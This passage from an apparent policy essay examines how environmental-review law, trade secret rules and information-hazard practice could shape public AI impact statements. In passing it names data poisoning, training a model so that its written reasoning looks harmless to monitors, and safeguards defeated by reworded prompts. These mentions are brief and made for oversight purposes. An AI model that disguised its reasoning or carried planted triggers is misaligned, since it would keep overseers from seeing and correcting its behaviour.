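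### Mothers for Peace and the risk of attack

West Loch left open whether an agency could skip a sensitive subject when the project itself was public knowledge. The question came up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant on the California coast. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, wanted to store spent fuel there in dry casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage facility.

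The commission refused. It argued that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision to count as an effect, that nobody could estimate the risk, and that NEPA doesn't require agencies to analyse the worst case. It also argued that a public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters.

In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the commission's arguments. On secrecy it relied on Weinberger, where the Supreme Court had assumed that the Navy must consider effects it could not publish. Security might change how the commission handled the subject, but the commission still had to study it. The judges also noted that residents could send the commission information even if they couldn't read its findings.

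Experts could likewise tell a regulator what they know about an AI model's risks without seeing the developer's test results. A comment procedure would need a confidential channel, since some of the experts' letters might be hazardous to publish.

The 2006 ruling left the conclusion to the commission. Its staff took comments on a draft supplement to the environmental assessment and in 2007 found that an attack would have no significant environmental impact. Some of the supporting material was not public. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing, where its representatives could examine that material under secrecy conditions and challenge the finding. The commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal because neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act gave the group a right to a closed hearing.

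The 2011 result follows from NEPA's link to FOIA. Under FOIA an agency either releases a record to anyone who asks or withholds it from everyone, with no provision for showing it only to trusted readers. The commission can give outsiders access to protected material in licensing cases, and sometimes does, but NEPA doesn't require it to. The group won a study and a chance to comment on the draft, but it couldn't test the evidence that the commission withheld.

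Not all federal appeals courts agree with the 2006 ruling. In 2009 the court for New Jersey and neighbouring states held that the commission did not have to study terrorist attacks when it renewed a plant's licence, because an attack was too far removed from the renewal. Courts would probably be more receptive to that reasoning after Seven County. However, it concerns cause and effect, and does not affect the Ninth Circuit's answer on secrecy.

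### Product applications at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the secrecy problem closest to that of an AI developer. Its approval of a drug or medical device is a federal action under NEPA. The applicant is a private company with trade secrets, and the law often forbids the FDA to reveal even that the company has applied. Categorical exclusions cover most approvals. For the others, the company normally writes an environmental assessment, which might examine what happens when a drug reaches rivers through sewage.

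CustomsMobile's *Environmental assessments and findings of no significant impact* reproduces the FDA's rule on confidential data as it stood in August 2026. Companies must leave data protected by federal trade secret and product laws out of the public part of the assessment. If the data bear on the environmental review, the company must submit them in a separate confidential section and summarise them in the assessment "to the extent possible". This duty to summarise improves on the Defense Department's rule, but the company decides, at least at first, what is possible, and it has a commercial reason to write a vague summary.

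The FDA's timing rules are less helpful to commenters. If an application is still secret, the agency considers releasing the environmental document before approval inconsistent with its confidentiality laws. The same applies to a full impact statement on a drug or device, which the FDA prepares before its decision but publishes only on approval. People can then comment, and their comments may lead the agency to consider withdrawing the approval. If the application is already public, the FDA must make diligent efforts to involve people earlier, within its disclosure rules. According to Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart E*, the agency includes comments and responses in the administrative record as far as the law allows.

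Commenting after approval makes some sense for a drug, because the FDA can order it off the market and most of the environmental harm builds up slowly. For an AI model, it would depend on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or shut it down if a commenter finds a serious flaw. Once a company has published the weights, nobody can recall them, though a late comment might still improve the next release.

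The FDA's rules still refer to CEQ regulations that have been withdrawn. The July 2026 text of the eCFR's *Environmental assessments* cites them in its definition of an assessment and in its provision on releasing assessments to the public. The confidentiality rule can operate without them, but it is unclear which procedure for public notice the FDA now has to follow.

### What the public gained

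It is hard to measure how much these rules improved decisions, because outsiders can't read the studies most likely to show an effect, but the cases give a rough idea. At West Loch, residents got neither a study of nuclear accidents nor an admission that one was needed. The Cannikin challengers had to sue to get documents that contradicted the official statement, and the documents did not change the outcome. At Diablo Canyon, residents obtained an analysis that the commission had refused to do, but part of its basis remained secret. Most of these gains came from lawsuits against a federal agency.

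An AI law would need to do more than copy the phrase "as provided by" FOIA. A developer's test results fall outside FOIA unless the developer files them with a federal agency. Exemption 1 protects information the government has classified, but most hazardous capability findings begin as private research. A legislature would have to write a separate rule for those findings.

It should also require the developer to disclose that a statement exists. That would be easy for a model already sold to the public. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders who don't know about the model can't ask for its impact statement. They would be in a similar position to the residents near West Loch.

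NEPA comes close to external review by requiring agencies to obtain comments from other federal agencies with relevant expertise, and it makes those comments public subject to FOIA. The EPA separately reviews other agencies' statements under the Clean Air Act, and the Defense Department's 2025 procedures provide for the EPA to see classified ones. The Cannikin challengers had good reason to fight for the EPA's comments, because EPA officials had no stake in the test and their comments could reveal a disagreement that the Atomic Energy Commission had a strong incentive to leave out of its own statement.

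## Trade secret claims over model details

A private AI developer can't classify its documents, so it will often claim trade secrecy when it wants to keep part of an impact statement from the public. How much this hinders commenters depends on which details are withheld, because the facts that rivals want most are usually not the ones commenters need.

| Detail | Why a developer guards it | What a commenter needs to judge risk |
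|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rivals could obtain the same sources and copy the mixture | Whether the developer removed dangerous material, and whether test questions got in |
| Computing power | Next to the model's scores, it shows how efficient the training was | A rough figure |
| Architecture | Rivals could copy the design | Seldom anything |
| Training methods | They are expensive to discover and cheap to copy | Whether the training could have distorted the tests |
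| Safeguard design | Rivals could copy it and attackers could study it | What the safeguards block, and how often testers got past them |
| Internal test results | Bad results put customers off, and publishing the questions spoils the test | Scores, methods and comparisons, in detail |

xAI, which makes the Grok models, defended secrecy over training data at length in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company argues that developers compete by finding data their rivals lack. A developer might train a legal model on court websites, as everyone does, but also on briefs that it collected itself. If xAI named its sources, competitors would go and get the ones they were missing. The size of its datasets and its way of cleaning them would also show rivals where their own training fell short.

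Commenters don't need most training-data details to assess risk. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that some of these details help outsiders judge whether test questions leaked into the training data, which would make the scores unreliable, and whether someone could have planted data to make the model misbehave. A developer could say whether it had checked for either problem without listing its data sources.

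Architecture matters less to commenters, and some of it may not stay secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators can estimate a model's size and some of its internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Trade secret law generally allows this kind of reverse engineering, so a fact that outsiders can work out from the product has a weak claim to protection.

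Training methods are probably the most valuable secrets on the list. Commenters need to know only a few things about them, such as whether the developer trained the model on questions similar to those in its safety tests. If the developer relies on reading the model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, commenters also need to know whether it trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. Answering these questions with a yes or no would give rivals very little useful information.

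Details of safeguards are harder to disclose safely. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with access to a developer's safety filters could learn how to bypass them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Commenters can still judge a safeguard by its results, such as how long skilled testers took to defeat it.

Test results are the model details commenters need most, and trade secret claims over them are usually the weakest. A model's score on a biology test doesn't help a competitor build a better model. A set of private test questions has commercial value because it cost money to write and stops being a fair test once the questions end up in a model's training data. Publishing one sample question, as the STREAM standard calls for, keeps the rest of the set private.

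### Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and Monsanto

If a developer files its statement with a federal agency, FOIA's Exemption 4 determines much of what the public can get. In the leading case, Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. Courts had long required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement because the statute requires only that the information be "confidential". Information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

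An AI developer can satisfy the privacy condition just by not publishing. However, Congress amended FOIA in 2016, after the newspaper made its request, and agencies may now withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In Seife v. FDA (2022), the federal appeals court in New York read this as harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. This restores some of the old requirement, so an agency shouldn't be able to withhold a test score only because the developer never published it.

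The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to release trade secrets without legal authority, with penalties that include up to a year in prison and dismissal. Since Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), companies have also been able to sue an agency to stop an unlawful release. Officials therefore have more reason to withhold than to release, since releasing too much may lead to prosecution and a lawsuit from a company that knows what is in the file, while withholding too much mainly risks a lawsuit from someone who hasn't read it.

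Neither law stops a legislature from ordering publication. The limit comes from the Fifth Amendment, which says that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to register its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose much of it. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

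- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and disclosure took nothing.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew the EPA could disclose the data and submitted them anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its products. Disclosure was not a taking.

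Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. It could not get an order blocking disclosure.

A legislature requiring AI impact statements could therefore avoid much of the difficulty by announcing the rule before developers submit anything and making compliance a condition of a licence. But US developers currently need no licence to release a model. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary sales of raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. Developers could cite that ruling against a disclosure law that applied to everyone on the market.

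### xAI v. Bonta

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers systems released since January 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. Hattingh notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

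xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued. It also posted a summary in general terms as a precaution.

The company argued that the law was a "per se" taking, meaning an outright appropriation, because the right to exclude others is the whole value of a secret. It also argued that the law was a regulatory taking, which courts assess by weighing the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the property. xAI said it had begun building models in 2023, before the bill existed, and that publication would give its advantage to rivals without giving consumers useful information. It cited Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), in which the federal appeals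 court in Boston ruled against a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients.

Hattingh doubts both arguments, the per se claim in particular, because no one appears to have won such a claim over trade secrets. xAI could disclose that it filters its data and keep its filtering method secret. AI regulation was just beginning when xAI started, so the company could hardly have relied on staying unregulated. Hattingh concedes that the law's reach back to 2022 is harder to defend, since a company cannot now choose to stay out of a market it entered years ago.

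The free speech argument depends on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI argues that California is compelling it to speak and that the court should apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Courts are more lenient toward rules on commercial speech. Under the intermediate test from Central Hudson (1980), the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Zauderer (1985) set a test that is easier still for the state to meet. It covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures, although judges disagree about how far it extends beyond misleading advertising.

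According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and trace possible biases. The state also says the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't named a trade secret it would have to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough for its takings claim. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes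 his view that it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on speech, perhaps by proving that the summaries have little use. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where a recent precedent helps California. Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report on price increases and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The court applied the intermediate test to the speech claim and rejected the takings claim against the law as a whole. PhRMA, the drug makers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026),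 the company argues that the Ninth Circuit's approach would let states demand anything from Hermès's reasons for its prices to Coca-Cola's formula.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case and mentioned earlier rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The district judge has paused his part of the case, and the duty to publish remains in force.

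xAI complains that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers. That objection would fail against a law requiring impact statements on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Hattingh expects laws aimed at catastrophic risk to be more secure for this reason, and because they exempt trade secrets. But how well an exemption works depends on the procedure for checking who uses it.

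The summaries produced so far under AB 2013 would be of little use to a commenter on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both complied without a lawsuit. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts the data behind its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These groups don't seem to reveal any trade secret, but they also seem too general to be useful to a biologist.

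### How often companies claim too much

Manufacturers often claim trade secrets under Oregon's drug-price law, where claiming is easy and nobody tests the claims. By May 2020, they had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. PhRMA put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Koh reports that the state had never published anything a company claimed as a secret. Some of these claims are surely valid, but the figures don't show how many.

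Chemical regulation has a longer record of confidentiality claims. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, companies could mark most of what they told the EPA as confidential, usually without explaining why, and the claims did not expire. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained confidential material. EPA officials said they challenged only about 14 claims a year, because each challenge took a lot of work, and that companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims. Companies evidently made some claims they weren't willing to defend, but this doesn't show that most claims were false, because the EPA presumably picked doubtful ones to challenge.

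In 2009 the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, counted about 17,000 chemicals whose identities were secret from the public, out of roughly 83,000 on the EPA's inventory.

Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules for chemicals in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. The EPA must review nearly all claims to keep a chemical's identity secret, and at least a quarter of the others, within 90 days. Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

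When the EPA updated the inventory in 2019, about 40,700 chemicals were in active use, and the identities of about 32,900 were public. Roughly 19% were therefore secret, about the same share as in 2009, although the 2009 count included inactive chemicals. In 2021 the EPA listed 390 more that it expected to move to the public inventory because companies had not kept up their claims. The correction for chemical identities was therefore small. Either many of the claims were sound, or having to write a justification does little to deter unsound ones. The first ten-year claims began to lapse only in June 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how many companies will renew them.

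TSCA also sorts information by type, which would suit AI. Companies can keep manufacturing processes and the proportions in a mixture confidential without justifying the claim in advance, and this protection has no ten-year limit. Health and safety studies generally get no protection, except for parts that would reveal a process or a mixture. An AI equivalent would protect training methods by default and require developers to publish test results.

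Drug regulation provides stronger evidence of what a reviewer can achieve. In October 2016 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. A company proposes redactions and justifies each in writing, and the agency decides whether to accept them. The EMA's report on the first year covers 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages. The agency accepted redactions for commercial confidentiality on about 0.01% of those pages, or roughly 130.

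The figure is so low partly because clinical reports describe trials, not how to make the drug, and the EMA's policy doesn't cover manufacturing data. Companies also redact details that could identify patients, but for privacy reasons. Even so, drug companies had argued for years that these reports were commercially sensitive, and most of their objections failed in a passage-by-passage review. In January 2020 the EU's highest court took a similar approach under the EU's general rules on access to documents. It rejected two drug companies' attempts to block the release of study reports, because a company must explain specifically how disclosing a passage would harm it.

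### Substantiation, expiry and the itemised index

The TSCA and EMA rules make it possible to question a claim without publishing the secret. Substantiation means the company has to explain in writing why a passage qualifies. A useful explanation for an AI model would cover what a competitor could do with the passage, how many people outside the company already know it, and whether anyone could discover it by using the model. In 2019 a federal appeals court found that the EPA had wrongly left a similar question about reverse engineering out of its TSCA rules. A developer that published a detail for one model but withheld it for the next would also have to explain the difference.

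How long protection should last depends on how quickly a secret loses its value. A chemical formula can stay valuable for decades, so ten years of protection may be reasonable. Details of an AI model's training probably lose their value much faster. A rule could end protection after two years, or when the developer withdraws the model, unless the developer explained why it was still needed. Publication would then come too late to help anyone comment on that model, but it would let outsiders check whether the original claim was honest. A developer that expected this check might claim less as secret.

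The itemised index comes from Vaughn v. Rosen (1973), in which a law professor sued for government reports on personnel management. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency had to list what it withheld and match each part to an exemption, with reasons, rather than just assert that a mass of documents was exempt. Without such a list, the requester couldn't contest the exemptions and the judge would have to read everything. Lawyers still call the list a Vaughn index.

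An agency normally has to produce the index only after someone sues, and no court can order one for documents that never leave a private company. A statute could require developers to publish an index with the draft. An entry might read, "Section 6, two paragraphs, the threshold at which the filter blocks a request; trade secret; expires when we replace the filter." A commenter could then argue that the developer should publish the filter's error rate even if the threshold stays secret. The index would also show whether the developer had withheld any results that its conclusion depends on, which the competent-reader test requires it to publish.

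### The developers' best case and the critics' reply

Developers have a serious argument, stronger than the one about consumers not caring. A company has little hope of recovering damages from a foreign state that steals its secrets. The danger of theft is real. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, and later added charges of economic espionage to benefit China's government.

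Competitors can use published model details without having to steal them. Small details can also be useful in combination, because a rival that knows which data, how much computing power and what kind of training produced a good result can skip many failed experiments. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. If those competitors care less about safety, the public also has a reason to want the details kept secret, because a leak might help them build a dangerous model sooner.

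Some advocates of outside scrutiny accept much of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous independent audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they write that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential" and require expertise to interpret.

The critics' best reply is that this argument justifies withholding how a model was built, but not its test results. A developer can publish its model's score on a weapons-related test, the human experts' scores and the prompting method without helping anyone train a competing model. Anyone able to break into the company would want the weights and code, and would gain little from the test scores.

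Critics also object that the company decides what to hide. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and note that food, drug and car makers all resisted disclosure rules that later made their products safer. They also mention that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images, which was possible only because the researchers could inspect the set. The label comparison is of limited help in court, because Massachusetts lost its case over cigarette ingredients. The training-image example is stronger, because it shows outsiders finding a harm that a developer might well have missed in its own summary.

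Critics have the stronger case on scores and test methods, and the EMA's experience suggests that a strict reviewer could reject most commercial claims over this material. Developers have the stronger case on training methods, since commenters would gain little from disclosure and the developers' loss would be permanent. Safeguards remain disputed, because the details of a filter could be unsafe to publish even if they were ruled not to be a trade secret.

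## Capability findings that are hazardous to publish

A developer whose trade secret claim fails can still argue that publishing a passage would help someone cause serious harm. This argument is harder to check than a commercial one because it depends on predicting what unidentified people would do. It is stronger for some kinds of findings than others, and many capability findings are fairly harmless.

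### What an attacker could learn

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, because a well-prepared person may be able to work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can have this effect. An attention hazard comes from pointing out the most promising of many options, which shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm, even when all the facts are already public.

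Bostrom's three other forms matter less for capability findings. They concern imitation, what a message reveals about its sender, and the effect of vivid wording. He also counts the loss of a firm's intellectual property as an information hazard, so his category can include trade secrets. The findings below belong to what he calls enemy hazard, where information makes an adversary stronger.

Publishing an overall risk rating, such as "medium" or "high", is close to harmless. An attacker could try every company's model without the ratings, though they might help him choose which to try first.

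Someone planning misuse can learn a little more from a score on a named test, such as that the model is good at finding errors in laboratory protocols. If the test is public and the model is on sale, anyone can run the test, so hiding the score protects very little. Outsiders can't reproduce scores that the developer obtained with the safeguards switched off, so publishing those reveals more, but they still don't explain how to cause harm.

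Many test items ask about general laboratory knowledge, but the answer to a hard question can be a usable piece of a method, which makes it a data hazard. STREAM addresses this problem with a redacted example question.

A description of which step of an attack the model helps with is the hardest case, because it is hazardous and also what an expert commenter would most want to read. Even without technical detail, it may be a serious attention hazard, since it shows an attacker where they can rely on the model and where they need other help.

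An unrepaired weakness in a safeguard is usually the most dangerous of the five to describe in full. An attacker can use it the same day, often without special skill. Commenters mainly need to know that the weakness exists, how serious it is, and when the developer expects to fix it.

The order is rough. For instance, a vague description of a step may be safer to publish than a very specific test question, and an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard matters little if the model behind it can't do anything dangerous.

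Withholding information can also attract attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it.

### The H5N1 papers

The main test of redaction combined with restricted circulation came from influenza research. By autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted a study of H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is very dangerous to people but does not spread easily among them. Both teams had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among humans. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether H5N1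 could gain this ability in mammals.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both H5N1 papers. In 2005, the board had reviewed the work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and recommended open publication. This time it advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The members were unanimous and judged that full publication would do more harm than good, according to Lab Online's *US biosecurity board speaks out on H5N1 concerns*.

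The government passed this advice to the journals in December. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the move unprecedented. The advice was not binding. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider the cuts only if there was a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and surveillance teams who needed them. The government said it was working on one. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

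By the end of March, officials still hadn't identified a secure way to share the methods. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes this to complex questions, "many of them legal issues", without naming any. Leaks may have been one concern, because many of the health officials who could have used the details worked in countries where the virus was circulating, and a US agency would have had little power to punish a leak there. Other possible obstacles were deciding who qualified for access and FOIA's all-or-nothing approach to release. The board's documents don't establish that any of these was the reason. In November 2012 the board still left the design of a channel to further discussion among governments, publishers and scientists.

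The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. Both teams had revised their papers after a meeting at the World Health Organization. The board's members also received unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. One author had clarified that the altered virus spread between ferrets through the air but did not kill the ferrets it infected that way. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

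The majority thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations could help surveillance teams. The members worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

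The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and that the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and a list of laboratory mutations could then distract surveillance teams. They also thought those teams had no way to detect a new strain before it spread.

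The members disagreed about whether the paper would soon help someone make a weapon, a largely factual question, even though they had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefing. NSABB later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". An AI developer's experts could presumably disagree in the same way over a test result, and a draft that reported only the majority's view would hide the disagreement from commenters.

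Both papers came out in 2012. According to the blog emptywheel, *Science* gave a whole issue to H5N1 and dropped its subscription requirement. Publication ended the argument over these two manuscripts but settled little about redaction. The arrangement that the board first recommended was never tested, because nobody received the withheld methods through a restricted channel. Publication also didn't prove the first recommendation wrong. The papers had changed in the meantime, and the board had asked Fouchier not to add information that would enable a virus both lethal and airborne. Misuse might also take years, or never come to light.

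The dispute shows that a redaction plan depends heavily on having a channel ready for sharing the withheld details. The journals had made such a channel a condition of the cuts, so its absence probably made full publication more likely, although the board did not give this as a reason. Even with a channel, the plan would have dealt only with the hazard from the data. The December announcement had revealed that airborne spread between mammals was possible, and the publicity drew attention to it.

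The board also concluded that scientists should identify such problems early in a project. An AI developer could do this by deciding, before it runs a dangerous-capability test, which results it will publish and who will see the rest.

### Four attributes that may justify withholding

NSABB afterwards described four attributes that might justify changing the content, timing or audience of an H5N1 paper:

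1. The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would require little or no further information, and the necessary skills and materials are easy to get.

A paper need not have all four attributes, and a single one can be decisive if it is extreme enough. The board thought only a very small share of research would qualify. It also suggested that scientists might delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were tested and widely available.

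The list works fairly well for capability findings if a dangerous model takes the place of the virus. A risk rating lacks the fourth attribute, because an attacker would still need to know nearly everything else. An unfixed safeguard weakness has the second, third and fourth attributes, and whether it has the first depends on what the model can do once someone gets past the safeguard.

The fourth attribute can change after publication. The board told reviewers to consider how fast technology spreads, and AI models themselves help make the necessary skills easier to get. A finding that only an expert could exploit this year may be usable in two years by a novice with a better model, and by then nobody can withdraw it. This is probably the strongest argument for withholding a passage, since the developer can still publish it later.

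The benefits of publication may also be small. Following the H5N1 dissenters, a reviewer should ask whether anyone could act on the finding. If only a few dozen specialists could use the details to correct the statement, an external reviewer could share the details privately with some of them instead.

Caution can also do harm. Delaying disclosure can amount to refusing it, because a comment that arrives after the decision is often worthless. Bostrom points out that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that people who work with secrets gain status from them. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing about it. His typology lists ways that true information can do harm, but he deliberately doesn't estimate how often they occur or weigh them against the benefits. A developer that cites an "information hazard" has therefore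 identified only a possible harm, and still has to show that it is likely.

### The case for publishing, from software security

Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, argue the opposite for software. In their field, a threat model is a document in which designers record what they are building, what could go wrong, what they did about it, and whether they did a good job. Companies usually keep these documents private, partly because they fear that publishing them would help attackers.

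Kohnfelder and Shostack think attackers gain little from a published threat model, because it describes how a product is protected, not how to break it. If publishing one would help an attacker, they argue, the product probably has a real flaw, and the company should fix the flaw rather than hide the document. They add that determined attackers work out their own plans anyway, and cite the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, where secrecy didn't keep out the Stuxnet computer worm.

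Defenders gain more from publication. Outside experts can notice a threat that the designers missed, and customers can see which risks they have to handle themselves. Critics can also argue about the actual design. When Apple and Google built their COVID exposure notification system, critics often objected to designs they had imagined, and a public document on risks and mitigations answered these objections.

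The proposal does not call for companies to publish everything. A company can remove trade secrets and write "Our trade secret X defends against Y", leaving customers to decide whether that is enough. It should still list threats that it has fully dealt with, so that readers can see what it considered.

The two also concede that publishing a threat with no adequate defence makes it easier to find and exploit, and they recommend a security review before publication to catch such cases. In their own work, they have found a threat model risky to disclose only where a product had already shipped and a fix would have broken compatibility with older versions. Even then, they would tell customers, who could decide to upgrade sooner.

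This position paper relies on the authors' long experience and a list of published threat models. They did no formal survey and leave testing their claims to future research. The companies that have published threat models so far may be the ones with the least to hide.

The comparison with AI is closest for safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers, such as filters, identity checks and account monitoring. The developer can change these in hours or weeks. It could publish the threats it considered and the general form of each defence, and commenters could point out what it had missed. A company that can't describe its defences even in general terms may be relying on nobody looking for gaps in them.

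The comparison fails where nobody can repair the flaw. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the weapon exploits a weakness in human bodies, and a vaccine can take years. The dangerous ability is also in the model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse or add a filter, but it may not be able to confirm that the ability is gone, and it cannot fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Some safeguard weaknesses are hard to repair too, because a trick that the developer thought it had blocked can work again when reworded.

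People who attack software can easily probe it thousands of times a day, so they will probably find a hidden flaw before long. Someone trying to make a weapon gets few attempts and may lose months to a wrong turn. Keeping secret which step a model helps with therefore protects the public more than hiding a software bug would. The Natanz example shows only that secrecy may not stop a very capable attacker. The worry with AI is mostly about less skilled people, who are the least able to work out the steps themselves.

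The people at risk also have fewer options. A customer who reads that a program has an unfixed flaw can upgrade, add a defence or buy something else, but someone who might be exposed to a pathogen can do none of these.

Software security already has a workable custom for repairable flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the details come out after the maker has fixed it. An AI impact statement could treat weaknesses in safeguards the same way, reporting in the draft that a weakness exists and adding the details once the developer has fixed it. If nobody can repair a flaw, the draft would have to describe the size of the risk and what the developer is doing to contain it, without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

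### A committee to decide hazard claims

Someone still has to decide which findings qualify. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for research papers, so that the hazard exception doesn't become a cover for selective secrecy. It uses four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release with the reason published at once. A research team that wants to restrict something would go through these steps:

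1. It convenes a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject.
2. The committee fills in and signs a template with five parts. These cover who could misuse the material, how and on what scale; how plausible and how severe the harm is; whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it; which disclosure level applies; and the date or condition for reconsidering. If a part is missing, that is itself a reason to refuse the restriction.
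3. The committee publishes a log entry with the disclosure level, the review date, the categories of material withheld, and the names of the members who signed.
4. Others may contest the restriction, the independence of the committee, or secrecy that continues past the review date. A new committee then decides, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

The rules are stricter for claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a model, which would include most of an AI impact statement. These claims need a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people. The chair must attest that the members completed the template in good faith. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer.

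The main advantage of the log is that committee members must sign each decision to withhold a finding and later review whether the reason still holds. Critics then know whom to challenge, and a regulator could look for patterns in the log, such as a company that withholds only its worst results.

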